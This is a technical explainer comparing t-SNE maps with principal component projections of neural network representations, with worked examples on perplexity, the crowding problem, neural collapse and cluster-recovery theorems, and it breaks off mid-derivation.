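# t-SNE maps of neural network representations compared with linear projections

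## Neural network representations and principal component plots

Researchers often begin studying what a neural network has learned by plotting its internal activity. The network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, and the plot shows each list as a dot. One common method, principal component analysis (PCA), which statisticians developed in the early twentieth century, projects the data onto the plane in which they are most spread out. Another, t-SNE, which dates from 2008, arranges the dots so that inputs with similar lists are close together. Groups of inputs that overlap in a PCA plot may be separate in a t-SNE map of the same network.

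### From an input to a point in space

A neural network consists of layers of units. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. An image might enter as a grid of pixel values, become 512 activations at the first layer and another 512 at the second, and leave the last layer as ten scores, one for each digit the image could show. Training adjusts the weights to make these scores accurate. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of that layer's activations, listed in a fixed order.

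A feature is a property of the input. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) treat a feature as the result of applying some function to the input. For example, whether a sentence contains the word "cake" is a feature, and so is whether the sentence is grammatical. A network can compute both without a dedicated unit for either, because the information may lie in a pattern across many activations.

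The paper's simplest experiment shows how the two terms are related. A small four-layer network receives a row of 32 binary digits and is trained to output two features. The easy feature is the value of one particular digit, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other digits is odd. The remaining digits are noise. Flipping any one of the four digits flips the hard feature, so the network has to combine all four, which takes much longer to learn than copying a digit. By the end of training, it outputs both features perfectly on unseen inputs.

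A vector of 512 numbers is a point in 512-dimensional space, just as a vector of two numbers is a point on a page. In both spaces, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Each input gives one point, so ten thousand inputs give a cloud of ten thousand points, which nobody can look at directly. Plotting the activations two at a time is impractical, since 512 units make 130,816 pairs. The individual axes are also hard to interpret. A column in an ordinary table might hold a person's age or the activity of a gene, but a single coordinate of a learned vector usually has no such interpretation (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016, *Embedding Projector*).

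So the cloud of points has to be flattened. In their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note that a flat picture usually loses some of the original information, and that methods differ mainly in what they lose. They defend the pictures as a way to find hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. In one of their examples, a map of scientific abstracts unexpectedly showed clusters of retracted papers. They also concede that a visual impression can be wrong and still be hard to dismiss.

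### Linear projections and principal components

The simplest way to flatten the cloud is a linear projection. The analyst picks a weight for each unit, multiplies each unit's activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a point's horizontal position. A second set of weights gives the vertical position, and both sets stay the same for every point.

There are many ways to choose the weights. An analyst who already has labels can take the average representation of one group, subtract the average of another and use the difference as an axis, an option that Smilkov and colleagues built into their visualisation tool. PCA needs no labels. It picks the directions along which the data vary most, and Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, gives the recipe:

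1. Centre the data: subtract from each unit's activations their average over all inputs.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) Σ x xᵀ, where x runs over the n centred representations. With 512 units this is a 512-by-512 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how far two units rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. The number λ, the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along v.
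4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and keep the top two. Each point's position along them gives its place in the plot.

The eigenvectors are the principal components (PCs). The first is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance explained by a component is its share of the total variance, which is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

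A feature, too, can explain variance. Lampinen and colleagues use linear regression to predict the whole representation from the feature's value alone, and then compute

R² = 1 − (mean squared distance from representation to prediction) / (mean squared distance from representation to overall average).

They fit the regression on one set of inputs and measure R² on another. For a feature with two values, the prediction is the average representation of all inputs that share the value. An R² of 0.6 means that this feature predicts 60% of the variation in the representations, leaving 40% for everything else the network represents.

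PCA has a good deal to recommend it. Each axis has a formula, so anyone can read off which units push a point to the right. The same formula places new inputs on the old axes: subtract the old averages, apply the old weights, and the new point takes its position among the others. t-SNE in its usual form lacks this, because, as de Bodt and colleagues explain, methods of its type learn only the positions of the points they receive and no function that leads from the original space to the map. PCA also gives the same picture each time. There are no settings to tune, and Shlens describes the answer as unique and independent of the user. (An axis can come out mirrored, and when two eigenvalues are equal the choice of directions between them is arbitrary, but neither changes the distances in the full set of components.)

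Projecting onto principal components can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it. If a PCA plot shows a gap between two groups of points, the groups are therefore at least that far apart in the original space. However, two points that coincide in the plot may still be far apart in directions the plot leaves out.

### When the first component mixes two groups

PCA chooses the directions along which the data vary most, assuming that large variances have important structure. Shlens calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect.

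Take 26 points on a page, in two horizontal rows. Group A has 13 points at height 1, with horizontal positions −6, −5 and so on up to 6. Group B has 13 points at the same horizontal positions, at height −1. The averages are already zero. The horizontal variance is 14, the vertical variance is 1, and the covariance between the two is 0, so the covariance matrix is

C = [14 0; 0 1].

The first principal component is the horizontal axis, with eigenvalue 14, and the second is the vertical axis, with eigenvalue 1. The first therefore explains 14/15, or 93%, of the variance. Projecting the data onto the horizontal axis places every point of group A exactly on a point of group B, so the two groups become indistinguishable. An analyst who kept only enough components to explain 90% of the variance would keep just the first and discard the second, which separates the groups perfectly but explains only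 7% of the variance.

*On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions* (Chang, 1983) proves that, for two normally distributed groups, the components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily carry more of the distance between the groups. In one of Chang's generated datasets, the information that separated the groups lay in the components with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so dropping the smallest component as noise would have discarded part of it.

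The trained network with the two features behaves similarly. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of its last layer before the output, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly. The hard feature barely affected the plot. They then kept only the top components of the representations and measured the network's accuracy on each feature. With two components, accuracy on the easy feature was still 100%, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

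The hard feature matters to what the network does. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the representations for its two values, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answers about the hard feature and, except at extreme sizes, left its answers about the easy one unchanged. Some linear projection must also separate the hard feature's two values, because the network computes its output for that feature as a weighted sum of these activations. PCA ranks that direction low because little variance lies along it, not because PCA is linear.

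This kind of imbalance seems to be common. Features that are simple, or that a network learns early, tend to take up more of the variance, and *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up discussion of these findings, points to similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. But easier features do not always take up more variance. In one of the 2024 experiments, an object's shape took up more of the variance than its colour in a ResNet, a type of image network, even though colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore cannot assume in advance which feature will fill the first two components in an unfamiliar network.

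PCA plots can also fail for reasons other than a feature's small variance. Shlens gives the example of a person on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends only on the wheel's angle, which no straight axis can recover. A plot with two linear axes also has too little room to show many groups that lie equally far apart.

### Clusters and the silhouette score

A cluster is a group of points closer to one another than to the rest, either in the original space or in the two-dimensional plot. A plot may merge clusters that are separate in the original space, or show clusters that do not exist there.

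"Closer" can also be interpreted in more than one way, as the two rows of points show. For most points in group A, the nearest neighbours are one unit away in the same row and the nearest point of group B is two units away, so the rows are clearly separate when judged by nearest neighbours. But a point at one end of group A's row is 12 units from the other end, and on average it is only slightly farther from group B than from the rest of group A.

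The most common numerical measure, the silhouette score, uses averages. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, defined it for each point as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance from the point to the others in its own group and b is the average distance to the points of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the point sits well inside its own group. Near 0 it lies between two groups, and near −1 it would fit better in the other one. The function that most Python users reach for, scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, takes a set of points with their labels and returns the average of s over all points. In work on neural networks the labels often come from a known feature, such as the digit in an image, so the score measures how well a given picture separates the values of that feature.

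In the two-row example, the scores computed from both components range from 0.12 in the middle of a row to 0.01 at its ends. On the first component alone every point scores about −0.08, and on the second alone every point scores 1. The scores from both components are low even though a straight line separates the two groups perfectly, because the long horizontal spread increases both a and b so much that the gap between the rows has little effect. Rousseeuw acknowledged this limit and recommended the measure for compact, roughly spherical clusters. A low silhouette score is therefore weak evidence that a network fails to distinguish two groups.

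A high score can also be misleading. Rousseeuw describes seven points in one spot and an eighth far away, which give an average score of 0.88 that reflects only the one outlier. The score is useful for comparing pictures because it stays the same when all distances are multiplied by a common factor, and the scale of a map is arbitrary.

### A method that keeps neighbours together

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it as a method that gives each data point a location in a two- or three-dimensional map, and as an improvement on an earlier technique that tended to crowd points into the middle. Where PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, t-SNE tries to keep each point near the points that were its closest neighbours in the original space, and it gives up accuracy about large distances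 to do so. Its axes have no formula and no meaning of their own. Smilkov and colleagues accordingly suggest PCA for examining the overall geometry of a dataset, and t-SNE for inspecting neighbourhoods as well as for finding clusters.

t-SNE might show groups that PCA hides because it works from each point's neighbours. In the two-row example, a point's neighbours mostly belong to its own group, even though the direction that separates the groups holds only 7% of the variance. t-SNE can use that information, while a plot of the first component discards it. But neighbours depend on distances, and every feature the network represents contributes to those distances. If several other features contribute enough, two inputs that share the hard feature may no longer be neighbours. Lampinen and colleagues saw both outcomes. With one easy feature in the network, t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat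 better than the top components did. Once they had added enough easy features, the hard feature became difficult to find in the t-SNE maps too.

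## How t-SNE computes a map

t-SNE works in two stages. It first converts the distances between representations into affinities, which are large for close neighbours and almost zero for all other pairs. It then gives every input a position in the plane and adjusts the positions until the affinities between them match the original ones as well as they can.

Both stages come from stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), a method Hinton and Roweis introduced in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* (2002). On images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, SNE separated the digits much more cleanly than a plot of the first two principal components did. Hinton and Roweis argued that PCA gives priority to large separations and so jumbles the boundaries between similar classes. However, they had avoided lookalike pairs such as 3 and 5, and they reported that SNE separated such pairs less cleanly when there were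 more classes. In 2008, van der Maaten and Hinton kept the overall scheme but changed how it computes affinities in the map, and gave each pair of points a single shared affinity.

### From distances to affinities

To measure how close input j is to input i, t-SNE centres a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve on the representation of i. It takes the height of the curve at j and divides it by the sum of the heights at all the other inputs:

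p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the two representations, k runs over every input except i, and σᵢ, the bandwidth, sets the width of the curve. The division makes the affinities from i to all other inputs add up to 1.

Suppose a point has three neighbours, at distances 1, 1 and 3, and a bandwidth of 1. The Gaussian heights are exp(−1/2) = 0.607 for each near neighbour and exp(−9/2) = 0.011 for the far one. Dividing by their sum, 1.224, gives affinities of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The far neighbour is three times as distant as each near one but has less than a fiftieth of its affinity. If the far neighbour were at distance 5, it would have about 1/160,000 of a near neighbour's affinity.

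### Perplexity and the search for a bandwidth

A single bandwidth would suit few datasets, because points lie densely in some regions and thinly in others. t-SNE therefore finds a separate bandwidth for each point. The user chooses one number for the whole dataset, the perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the affinities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If a point has equal affinity to k neighbours and none to any other point, its perplexity is k. In the example, the perplexity is about 2.1 because the two near neighbours count fully and the far one hardly counts. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours and say typical values are between 5 and 50.

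A wider curve spreads the affinities more evenly, so perplexity rises with the bandwidth. A binary search can therefore find the bandwidth that matches a requested perplexity. If the user asks for 2.5 in the example, a bandwidth of 1 gives 2.09, which is too low, and a bandwidth of 2 gives 2.77, which is too high. The midpoint, 1.5, gives 2.49, and a few more steps bring the perplexity close enough to 2.5. Raising the bandwidth from 1 to 1.5 increases the far neighbour's affinity from 0.009 to 0.078. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that each perplexity has a unique matching bandwidth.

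Because the bandwidth adapts to the data, the affinities reflect which points are close relative to the others, not absolute distances. If every distance grows tenfold, so does every bandwidth, and the affinities stay the same. They also stay the same if every squared distance increases by the same constant.

According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), most implementations keep each point's affinities only to its nearest neighbours and set the rest to zero. The number of neighbours is at most three times the perplexity. At the common default perplexity of 30, that is up to 90 neighbours, or less than 1% of a dataset of 10,000 inputs.

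Even the exact sizes of the remaining affinities may matter little. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, replaced the Gaussian affinities with equal ones between each point and its 15 nearest neighbours. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, this produced almost the same map. To a good approximation, then, t-SNE uses only the list of each point's nearest neighbours.

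### One affinity for each pair

The affinity from i to j usually differs from the affinity from j to i. If an outlier's nearest neighbours all lie in a distant dense group, t-SNE gives the outlier a wide bandwidth to reach them, so its affinities to them are large. The points in the group have many closer neighbours, so their affinities to the outlier are close to zero.

SNE used both numbers. t-SNE averages them and divides by n, the number of inputs, so that the affinities of all ordered pairs add up to 1:

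p(i, j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this average to handle outliers. With one bandwidth for all pairs, an outlier would have tiny affinities to every other point, so its position in the map would hardly affect the result. With the average, each point's affinities add up to more than 1/(2n), so every point influences the layout. An unusual input therefore stays linked to the nearest group, however far away that group is.

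### The crowding problem and the Student-t kernel

t-SNE also computes affinities between points in the map. SNE used a Gaussian for these, as it did for the original data, and points tended to bunch up in the middle of its maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton attributed this to a lack of room in the map, which they called the crowding problem.

In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page only three can. Volume in ten dimensions also grows much faster with radius than area does on the page. A ten-dimensional ball of radius 2 has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so if points fill it evenly, there are 1,023 points at distances between 1 and 2 from the centre for every point within distance 1. A disc of radius 2 has only four times the area of a disc of radius 1. If the disc of radius 1 holds one point, a disc would need a radius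 of 32 to hold all 1,024 at the same density.

A map that shows short distances correctly must therefore place moderately distant points much too far apart. In SNE, each of these misplaced points exerts a slight pull towards the centre, and there are so many of them that together they squeeze the map inwards and close the gaps between clusters.

t-SNE's remedy is to use a curve with a heavier tail in the map, the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. If m(i, j) is the distance between two points in the map, then

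w(i, j) = 1 / (1 + m(i, j)²) and q(i, j) = w(i, j) / Z,

where Z is the sum of w over all ordered pairs and q(i, j) is the affinity in the map. This curve falls much more slowly than a Gaussian, so a pair with a low affinity can be a long way apart in the map.

In the three-neighbour example, the ratio between a near affinity and the far one is exp(4) = 54.6. Suppose a near neighbour sits at map distance 1, where w = 1/2. To match the ratio, the far neighbour needs w = 0.5/54.6 = 0.00916, so 1 + m² = 109.2 and m is about 10.4. A Gaussian with bandwidth 1 would have put it at 3, its original distance. The same calculation for other distances shows how fast the stretching grows:

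| Original distance | Affinity relative to a neighbour at distance 1 | Matching map distance, Gaussian | Matching map distance, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 3 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 0.00055 | 4 | 60.1 |

A modest gap between two groups of representations can thus become a wide one in the map. The distortion is always in this direction, although no real map reaches all these distances at once, because each point's position depends on many others and the smallest affinities have almost no influence.

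Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on 6,000 MNIST images, and their map separated all ten digits almost perfectly, including those that look alike. A classifier that labelled each image by its nearest neighbour in a variant of the map had an error rate of 5.13%, compared with 5.75% when it used the original 784 pixel values. They compared t-SNE with seven other methods but not with a plot of principal components, as they used PCA only to prepare the data.

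### The loss

t-SNE scores a map by how far its affinities differ from the original ones. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another:

loss = Σ p(i, j) log [p(i, j) / q(i, j)]

The loss is zero only when the two sets of affinities agree exactly. Each pair's term is weighted by p(i, j), so separating close neighbours adds more to the loss than placing distant points together. If two close neighbours have an affinity of 0.01 but the map places them far apart, with a map affinity of 0.0001, their term is 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.046. If two distant points have an affinity of 0.0001 but the map places them side by side, with a map affinity of 0.01, their term is about −0.00046, which is negative and a hundred times smaller in magnitude.

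The second mistake, placing unrelated points close together, is penalized only indirectly. Map affinities add up to 1, so any affinity the map assigns to two unrelated points leaves less for pairs of true neighbours. This penalty is much smaller than the one for separating neighbours, an asymmetry Hinton and Roweis had already pointed out in SNE. As a result, t-SNE loses accuracy about large distances first.

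### Attraction and repulsion

No formula gives the positions with the lowest loss, so t-SNE starts from a provisional layout and improves it in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which moving a point would raise the loss fastest, and moves the point the other way. With yᵢ for the position of point i in the map, the gradient is

4 Σⱼ (p(i, j) − q(i, j)) w(i, j) (yᵢ − yⱼ).

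If the original affinity p is larger than the map affinity q, the two points are too far apart in the map, and the step moves them closer. If q is larger, the step moves them apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs between the map points.

Splitting the bracket gives two forces. Attraction comes from the terms with p, so it acts almost entirely between neighbours. Repulsion comes from the terms with q and acts between all pairs. Without repulsion, attraction would collapse the whole map to a single point.

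Attraction also falls off more slowly with distance than repulsion. For a given p, attraction is proportional to m/(1 + m²), which is greatest at a map distance of 1 and then falls roughly as 1/m. Repulsion is proportional to m/(1 + m²)², which peaks at about 0.58 and then falls roughly as 1/m³. Two groups of neighbours that the early steps have separated can therefore still pull each other back together. SNE had no such long-range attraction and relied on random jitter, which was slowly reduced, to find good layouts.

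Two clusters that share no neighbours only repel each other. This repulsion is weak at a distance, so it has little effect on how far apart the clusters end up or which one lies to the left.

Most implementations strengthen the attraction during the first steps, a technique called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the original affinities by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. Modern programs usually multiply them by 12 for 250 steps, according to Böhm and colleagues. The points gather into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past one another into a better arrangement. Afterwards the multiplier returns to 1. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) points out that early exaggeration doesn't change the loss itself, only which solution the program reaches and how quickly.

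Böhm and colleagues found that leaving the multiplier on to the end changed the map. At the normal setting, the ten MNIST digits formed separate clusters with little white space between them. With a multiplier of 4, the clusters shrank, the white space grew, and similar-looking digits formed two groups, one of 4, 7 and 9 and the other of 3, 5 and 8. With a multiplier of 30, all the clusters joined up.

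UMAP, the main alternative to t-SNE, belongs on the same scale. It also builds a graph of nearest neighbours, pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. But for each attraction it applies, it computes repulsion from only a few randomly chosen points, five by default, rather than between all pairs. Böhm and colleagues showed that this shortcut greatly weakens the repulsion, and that UMAP's picture of MNIST resembles a t-SNE map with the multiplier fixed at about 4. UMAP's tighter clusters and wider gaps are therefore not evidence that it has found better-separated groups.

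### Locality and nonlinearity

t-SNE differs from PCA in its locality and in its nonlinearity, and the two have separate causes. Locality comes from the affinities, which vanish for distant pairs, and from the loss, which is highest when neighbours end up apart. The two rows of 13 points from the previous section show the effect. For the point in the middle of one row, with a bandwidth of 1, 82% of the total affinity goes to points in its own row, although they are only 12 of the 25 other points.

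t-SNE is nonlinear because it can adjust the position of each input separately. A map of 10,000 inputs has 20,000 adjustable coordinates, whereas a PCA plot of 512 units depends on 1,024 weights, two for each unit, which are the same for every input. t-SNE can therefore bend, cut or stretch the cloud of points differently in different places. The axes have no meaning because moving to the right may correspond to one change in the representation at the top of the map and to another at the bottom.

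Like t-SNE, metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) places each point freely, but it tries to reproduce all the distances, large and small. De Bodt and colleagues compared the methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had converted into vectors of 768 numbers. A plot of the first two principal components, which explained 6.6% of the variance, was a fuzzy cloud, and the MDS plot was fuzzier. The t-SNE map had many clusters that matched topics, such as video games and mathematics. Their explanation is that distances in so many dimensions tend to be nearly equal, so a flat picture cannot reproduce them usefully, while the order of the nearest neighbours still carries information. They coloured the plots by clusters from a UMAP plot. This makes neighbour-based methods look better, but the result still suggests that the focus on near neighbours contributes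 more to the visible clusters than nonlinearity does.

t-SNE's focus on local neighbourhoods can only bring out a feature that affects which points are neighbours. In two of van der Maaten and Hinton's maps, another feature interfered with grouping images by object or person. One dataset showed objects, including four toy cars, from 72 angles. Different cars looked so alike at the same angle that t-SNE aligned the four by angle and did not clearly separate them. In a set of face photographs, some people's pictures split into two clusters, usually because of differences in head direction, expression or glasses.

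Those maps used raw pixels, and van der Maaten and Hinton suggested that t-SNE would often do better on the representations inside a neural network. Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature illustrates why. Flipping one of its four digits changes the answer but moves the raw input by the smallest possible distance, so an input's nearest neighbours include several with the opposite answer. A map of the raw inputs could hardly separate inputs with different answers. A trained network can move them apart, which changes the neighbours t-SNE uses.

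### The starting layout

The loss is not convex. It has many local minima, and the program settles in one near its starting point. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) studied an idealised version with perfectly round data. They showed that, if two unproven conjectures hold, this version has infinitely many layouts at which the gradient is zero, even when rotated and mirrored copies count as the same layout.

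Van der Maaten and Hinton started t-SNE with points at random positions close to the centre of the map and found that quality varied little from run to run. This is truer of neighbourhoods than of the overall arrangement. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman sampled 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE produced a knot from a random start, but a circle when they started it from the first two principal components, scaled down to a tiny size.

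They then tested both starts on three datasets of between 320,000 and 820,000 biological cells. The correlation between distances in the map and distances in the original data rose from 0.32, 0.36 and 0.18 with random starts to 0.59, 0.66 and 0.28 with PCA starts. They also mapped random subsets of the cells and checked whether the points landed in the same places as in the full map. On this measure, the correlation rose from 0.29, 0.33 and 0.06 to 0.95, 0.98 and 0.92. UMAP improved similarly when it had an informative start.

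Initializing t-SNE with PCA is therefore the better default, but it complicates comparisons between the two methods. The forces in t-SNE have little effect on where separate clusters lie relative to one another, so much of that arrangement carries over from the first two principal components. The local groupings are stronger evidence of what t-SNE adds.

### Perplexity and other settings

openTSNE's *Preserving global structure*, a guide to a widely used t-SNE program, describes perplexity as a trade-off: low values emphasise local structure and high values preserve more of the global structure. In the two-row example, a bandwidth of 1 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6. If the user raises the perplexity to about 21, the middle point's share of affinity within its own row drops from 82% to 52%, when an even split among all the points would give 48%. The rows are the same, but the affinities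 now barely distinguish them. With only 26 points, 21 is an extreme setting. The same can happen in a large dataset if a group is much smaller than the perplexity, because its members then have to find most of their neighbours outside it.

Hinton and Roweis showed that with very large bandwidths, SNE no longer gives nearby points more weight and in effect matches squared distances across all pairs, much as MDS does.

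Users of t-SNE also choose how to measure distance. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) maps the representations of a network that recognises speech from sound and lip movements, with 500 samples for each viseme, a group of speech sounds that look alike on the lips. It uses a perplexity of 30, an early exaggeration of 15, 5,000 steps and a PCA start. It also replaces ordinary distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. This can change which inputs are neighbours, and therefore change the map.

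They ran t-SNE three times and kept plots that had a low loss, preserved neighbourhoods well and looked appealing. Van der Maaten and Hinton defended choosing the best of several runs on the grounds that the aim is to see structure in the existing data, not to predict new data. This defence is weaker when the map is used as evidence that a network separates certain groups, because a tidy picture is more likely to be chosen. The run with the lowest loss isn't always the best one either. In some of Haridas and Murray's examples, a map with a lower loss showed the clusters less well.

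### PCA before t-SNE

Many t-SNE maps are computed from representations that have already been reduced to fewer dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced all their data to 30 principal components to speed up the distance calculations and remove some noise. Böhm and colleagues reduced MNIST from 784 dimensions to 50, and de Bodt and colleagues give 10 to 100 dimensions as the usual range.

This step can discard features that t-SNE might otherwise show. In the two-row example, keeping only the first component merges the rows, and t-SNE cannot separate them afterwards.

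With 30 or 50 components, the danger of losing a feature is smaller. The average squared distance between two points is twice the total variance, so if the discarded components explain 1% of the variance, they also account for 1% of the average squared distance. Features confined to them would often have had little effect on the map. But neighbours are much closer together than typical pairs, so a direction with little variance may account for a large part of the distance between them, as the vertical direction does in the two rows. An analyst looking for a subtle feature can check whether it was lost by making the map again from the full representations or with several times as many components.

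## Theory: why t-SNE can show clusters that the first principal components hide

In the two-row example, PCA hid the groups because the gap between them accounted for little of the variance. But a plot of two components can also hide groups whose differences account for most of the variance, if there are too many groups for two axes to separate.

### Equidistant clusters on two axes

Suppose a network represents K classes as K clusters of equal size, with every pair of cluster centres the same distance apart. Three such centres fit in a plane, but K centres need K − 1 dimensions. Because the arrangement is symmetrical, the centres vary equally in each of these dimensions, so two principal components keep 2/(K − 1) of the variance between clusters.

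Squared distances between centres shrink by the same factor on average. The typical gap in the plot (the root-mean-square over all pairs) is therefore √(2/(K − 1)) of its true size:

| Number of clusters | Dimensions the centres span | Between-cluster variance kept by two components | Typical gap, relative to true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 10 | 9 | 22% | 47% |
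| 100 | 99 | 2% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.2% | 4% |

No other projection onto two perpendicular axes does better over all pairs. An analyst can choose an axis that preserves the full distance between two cluster centres, but all the other centres then project to the same point on that axis.

Projecting onto the first principal components shrinks the gaps between clusters, but each cluster keeps its full width along each axis. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* illustrates this with ten clusters of 100 points in ten dimensions. The points in each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, and the cluster centres are 1.41 apart, or about seven standard deviations. On two components, the centres are typically only 3.3 standard deviations apart, and many pairs are closer. If the ten centres form an evenly spaced ring, adjacent centres are 1.4 standard deviations apart and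 their clusters overlap.

t-SNE works from distances in all ten dimensions. In this example, the average squared distance is 0.8 between points in the same cluster and 2.8 between points in different clusters, so nearly all of a point's closest neighbours belong to its own cluster. The t-SNE map of these data separates the clusters.

Even when a flat map can place points freely, it has to enlarge the gaps between many equidistant clusters, relative to the size of the clusters, to keep them apart. t-SNE does this. *Cluster and then Embed* describes a test with 5,000 points in ten equidistant clusters, which overlapped heavily in the PCA plot but separated in the t-SNE map. The paper's own method flattens each cluster individually, then arranges the flattened clusters so that the distances between them match the originals as closely as possible. With this method the clusters still overlapped,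 because they settled into a ring with room for only about four of them side by side. Doubling the target distances between clusters removed almost all the overlap.

### Neural collapse in trained classifiers

Some trained networks produce almost equidistant clusters. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image network on seven datasets. They kept training after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly, and tracked the representations in the last layer before the output.

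The representations of each class contracted towards their average. The class averages approached equal distances from the overall centre, and the angles between them, measured from that centre, approached the widest angle that all pairs can share. The class averages therefore also approached equal distances from one another. Papyan and colleagues named this process neural collapse.

Complete collapse would make a PCA plot easy to read, because all images of a class would fall on one point and ten classes would normally appear as ten separate dots. Classes overlap in a PCA plot when the spread remaining within them is large compared with the shrunken gaps between classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, one of the seven datasets, a small spread is enough to make them overlap.

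Real networks usually retain some spread within each class. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree, beginning before the network reaches perfect training accuracy and continuing gradually afterwards. The spread also depends on which images the researcher plots. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse did not carry over to test images for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

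In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) examined another CIFAR-10 network layer by layer. In the late layers, most pairs of classes were nearly at right angles, roughly as neural collapse predicts. But the classes often formed long ellipsoids rather than tight clusters, and these stretched back towards the origin, where they overlapped.

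When Hoyt and Owen computed the principal components from all ten classes, the planes, cars, ships and trucks overlapped heavily on the first two. Components computed from those four classes alone gave a clearer view. The calculation above predicts this kind of improvement, since the typical gap on the first two components is 82% of its true size for four equidistant clusters and 47% for ten.

Neural collapse concerns only the classes that a network learns to distinguish, and only when each class has the same number of examples. It does not describe features of unequal strength, such as the easy and hard features in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

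### Theorems on cluster recovery

Several theorems give conditions under which SNE or t-SNE keeps clusters together. Shaham and Steinerberger (2017) proved the earliest in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters*. It applies to N clusters of equal size, each at most one unit across, with gaps of at least √(5 ln N) between them. For ten clusters, the gaps must be at least 3.4 units, or 2.1 units if the map is two-dimensional.

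They judged a map by picking two points from the same cluster and counting how many points in the map lie at least as close to the first as the second does. If clusters stay separate, this count cannot exceed the size of a cluster. They proved that in the SNE map with the lowest possible loss, the average logarithm of this count is at most 200 ln(2a) for clusters of a points each, regardless of the number of clusters.

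However, the constant is so large that the theorem excludes nothing in practice. Even with two points per cluster, a completely scrambled map would satisfy the bound unless the dataset had more than 10¹²⁰ points. The theorem covers SNE and a variant of t-SNE, but not standard t-SNE, which normalises its map affinities over all pairs at once. Shaham and Steinerberger's simulation is more persuasive. In it, SNE placed ten well-separated clusters from 100 dimensions in ten separate stretches of a single line.

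Later theorems follow the steps of the t-SNE program itself. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, required two properties of the data:

- Clusters are roughly spherical. Each point has just over half of its cluster within some typical distance, and no two points in the cluster are much closer than that.
- Clusters are well separated. Points in different clusters are farther apart than the typical distance within either cluster, by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

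The result also requires that no cluster be much smaller than average. Under these conditions, and with suitable settings, t-SNE separates every cluster with a probability of at least 99% over the random starting positions. "Separates" here means that, in the map, the distance between any two points in a cluster is at most half the distance from either of them to any point outside it.

### Why clusters shrink but stay apart

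The theorem of Arora and colleagues builds on a result by Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, about early exaggeration, with α for the multiplier on the attraction. The map starts inside a tiny square, 0.02 wide. At such short distances the factor w(i, j) in the gradient is almost exactly 1, and repulsion is weak compared with the multiplied attraction. With a step size of h, which scales every move, the new position of point i is

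yᵢ + Σⱼ αh p(i, j) (yⱼ − yᵢ) + a small error,

where j runs over the other points in the same cluster. The error contains the repulsion and the pull from other clusters.

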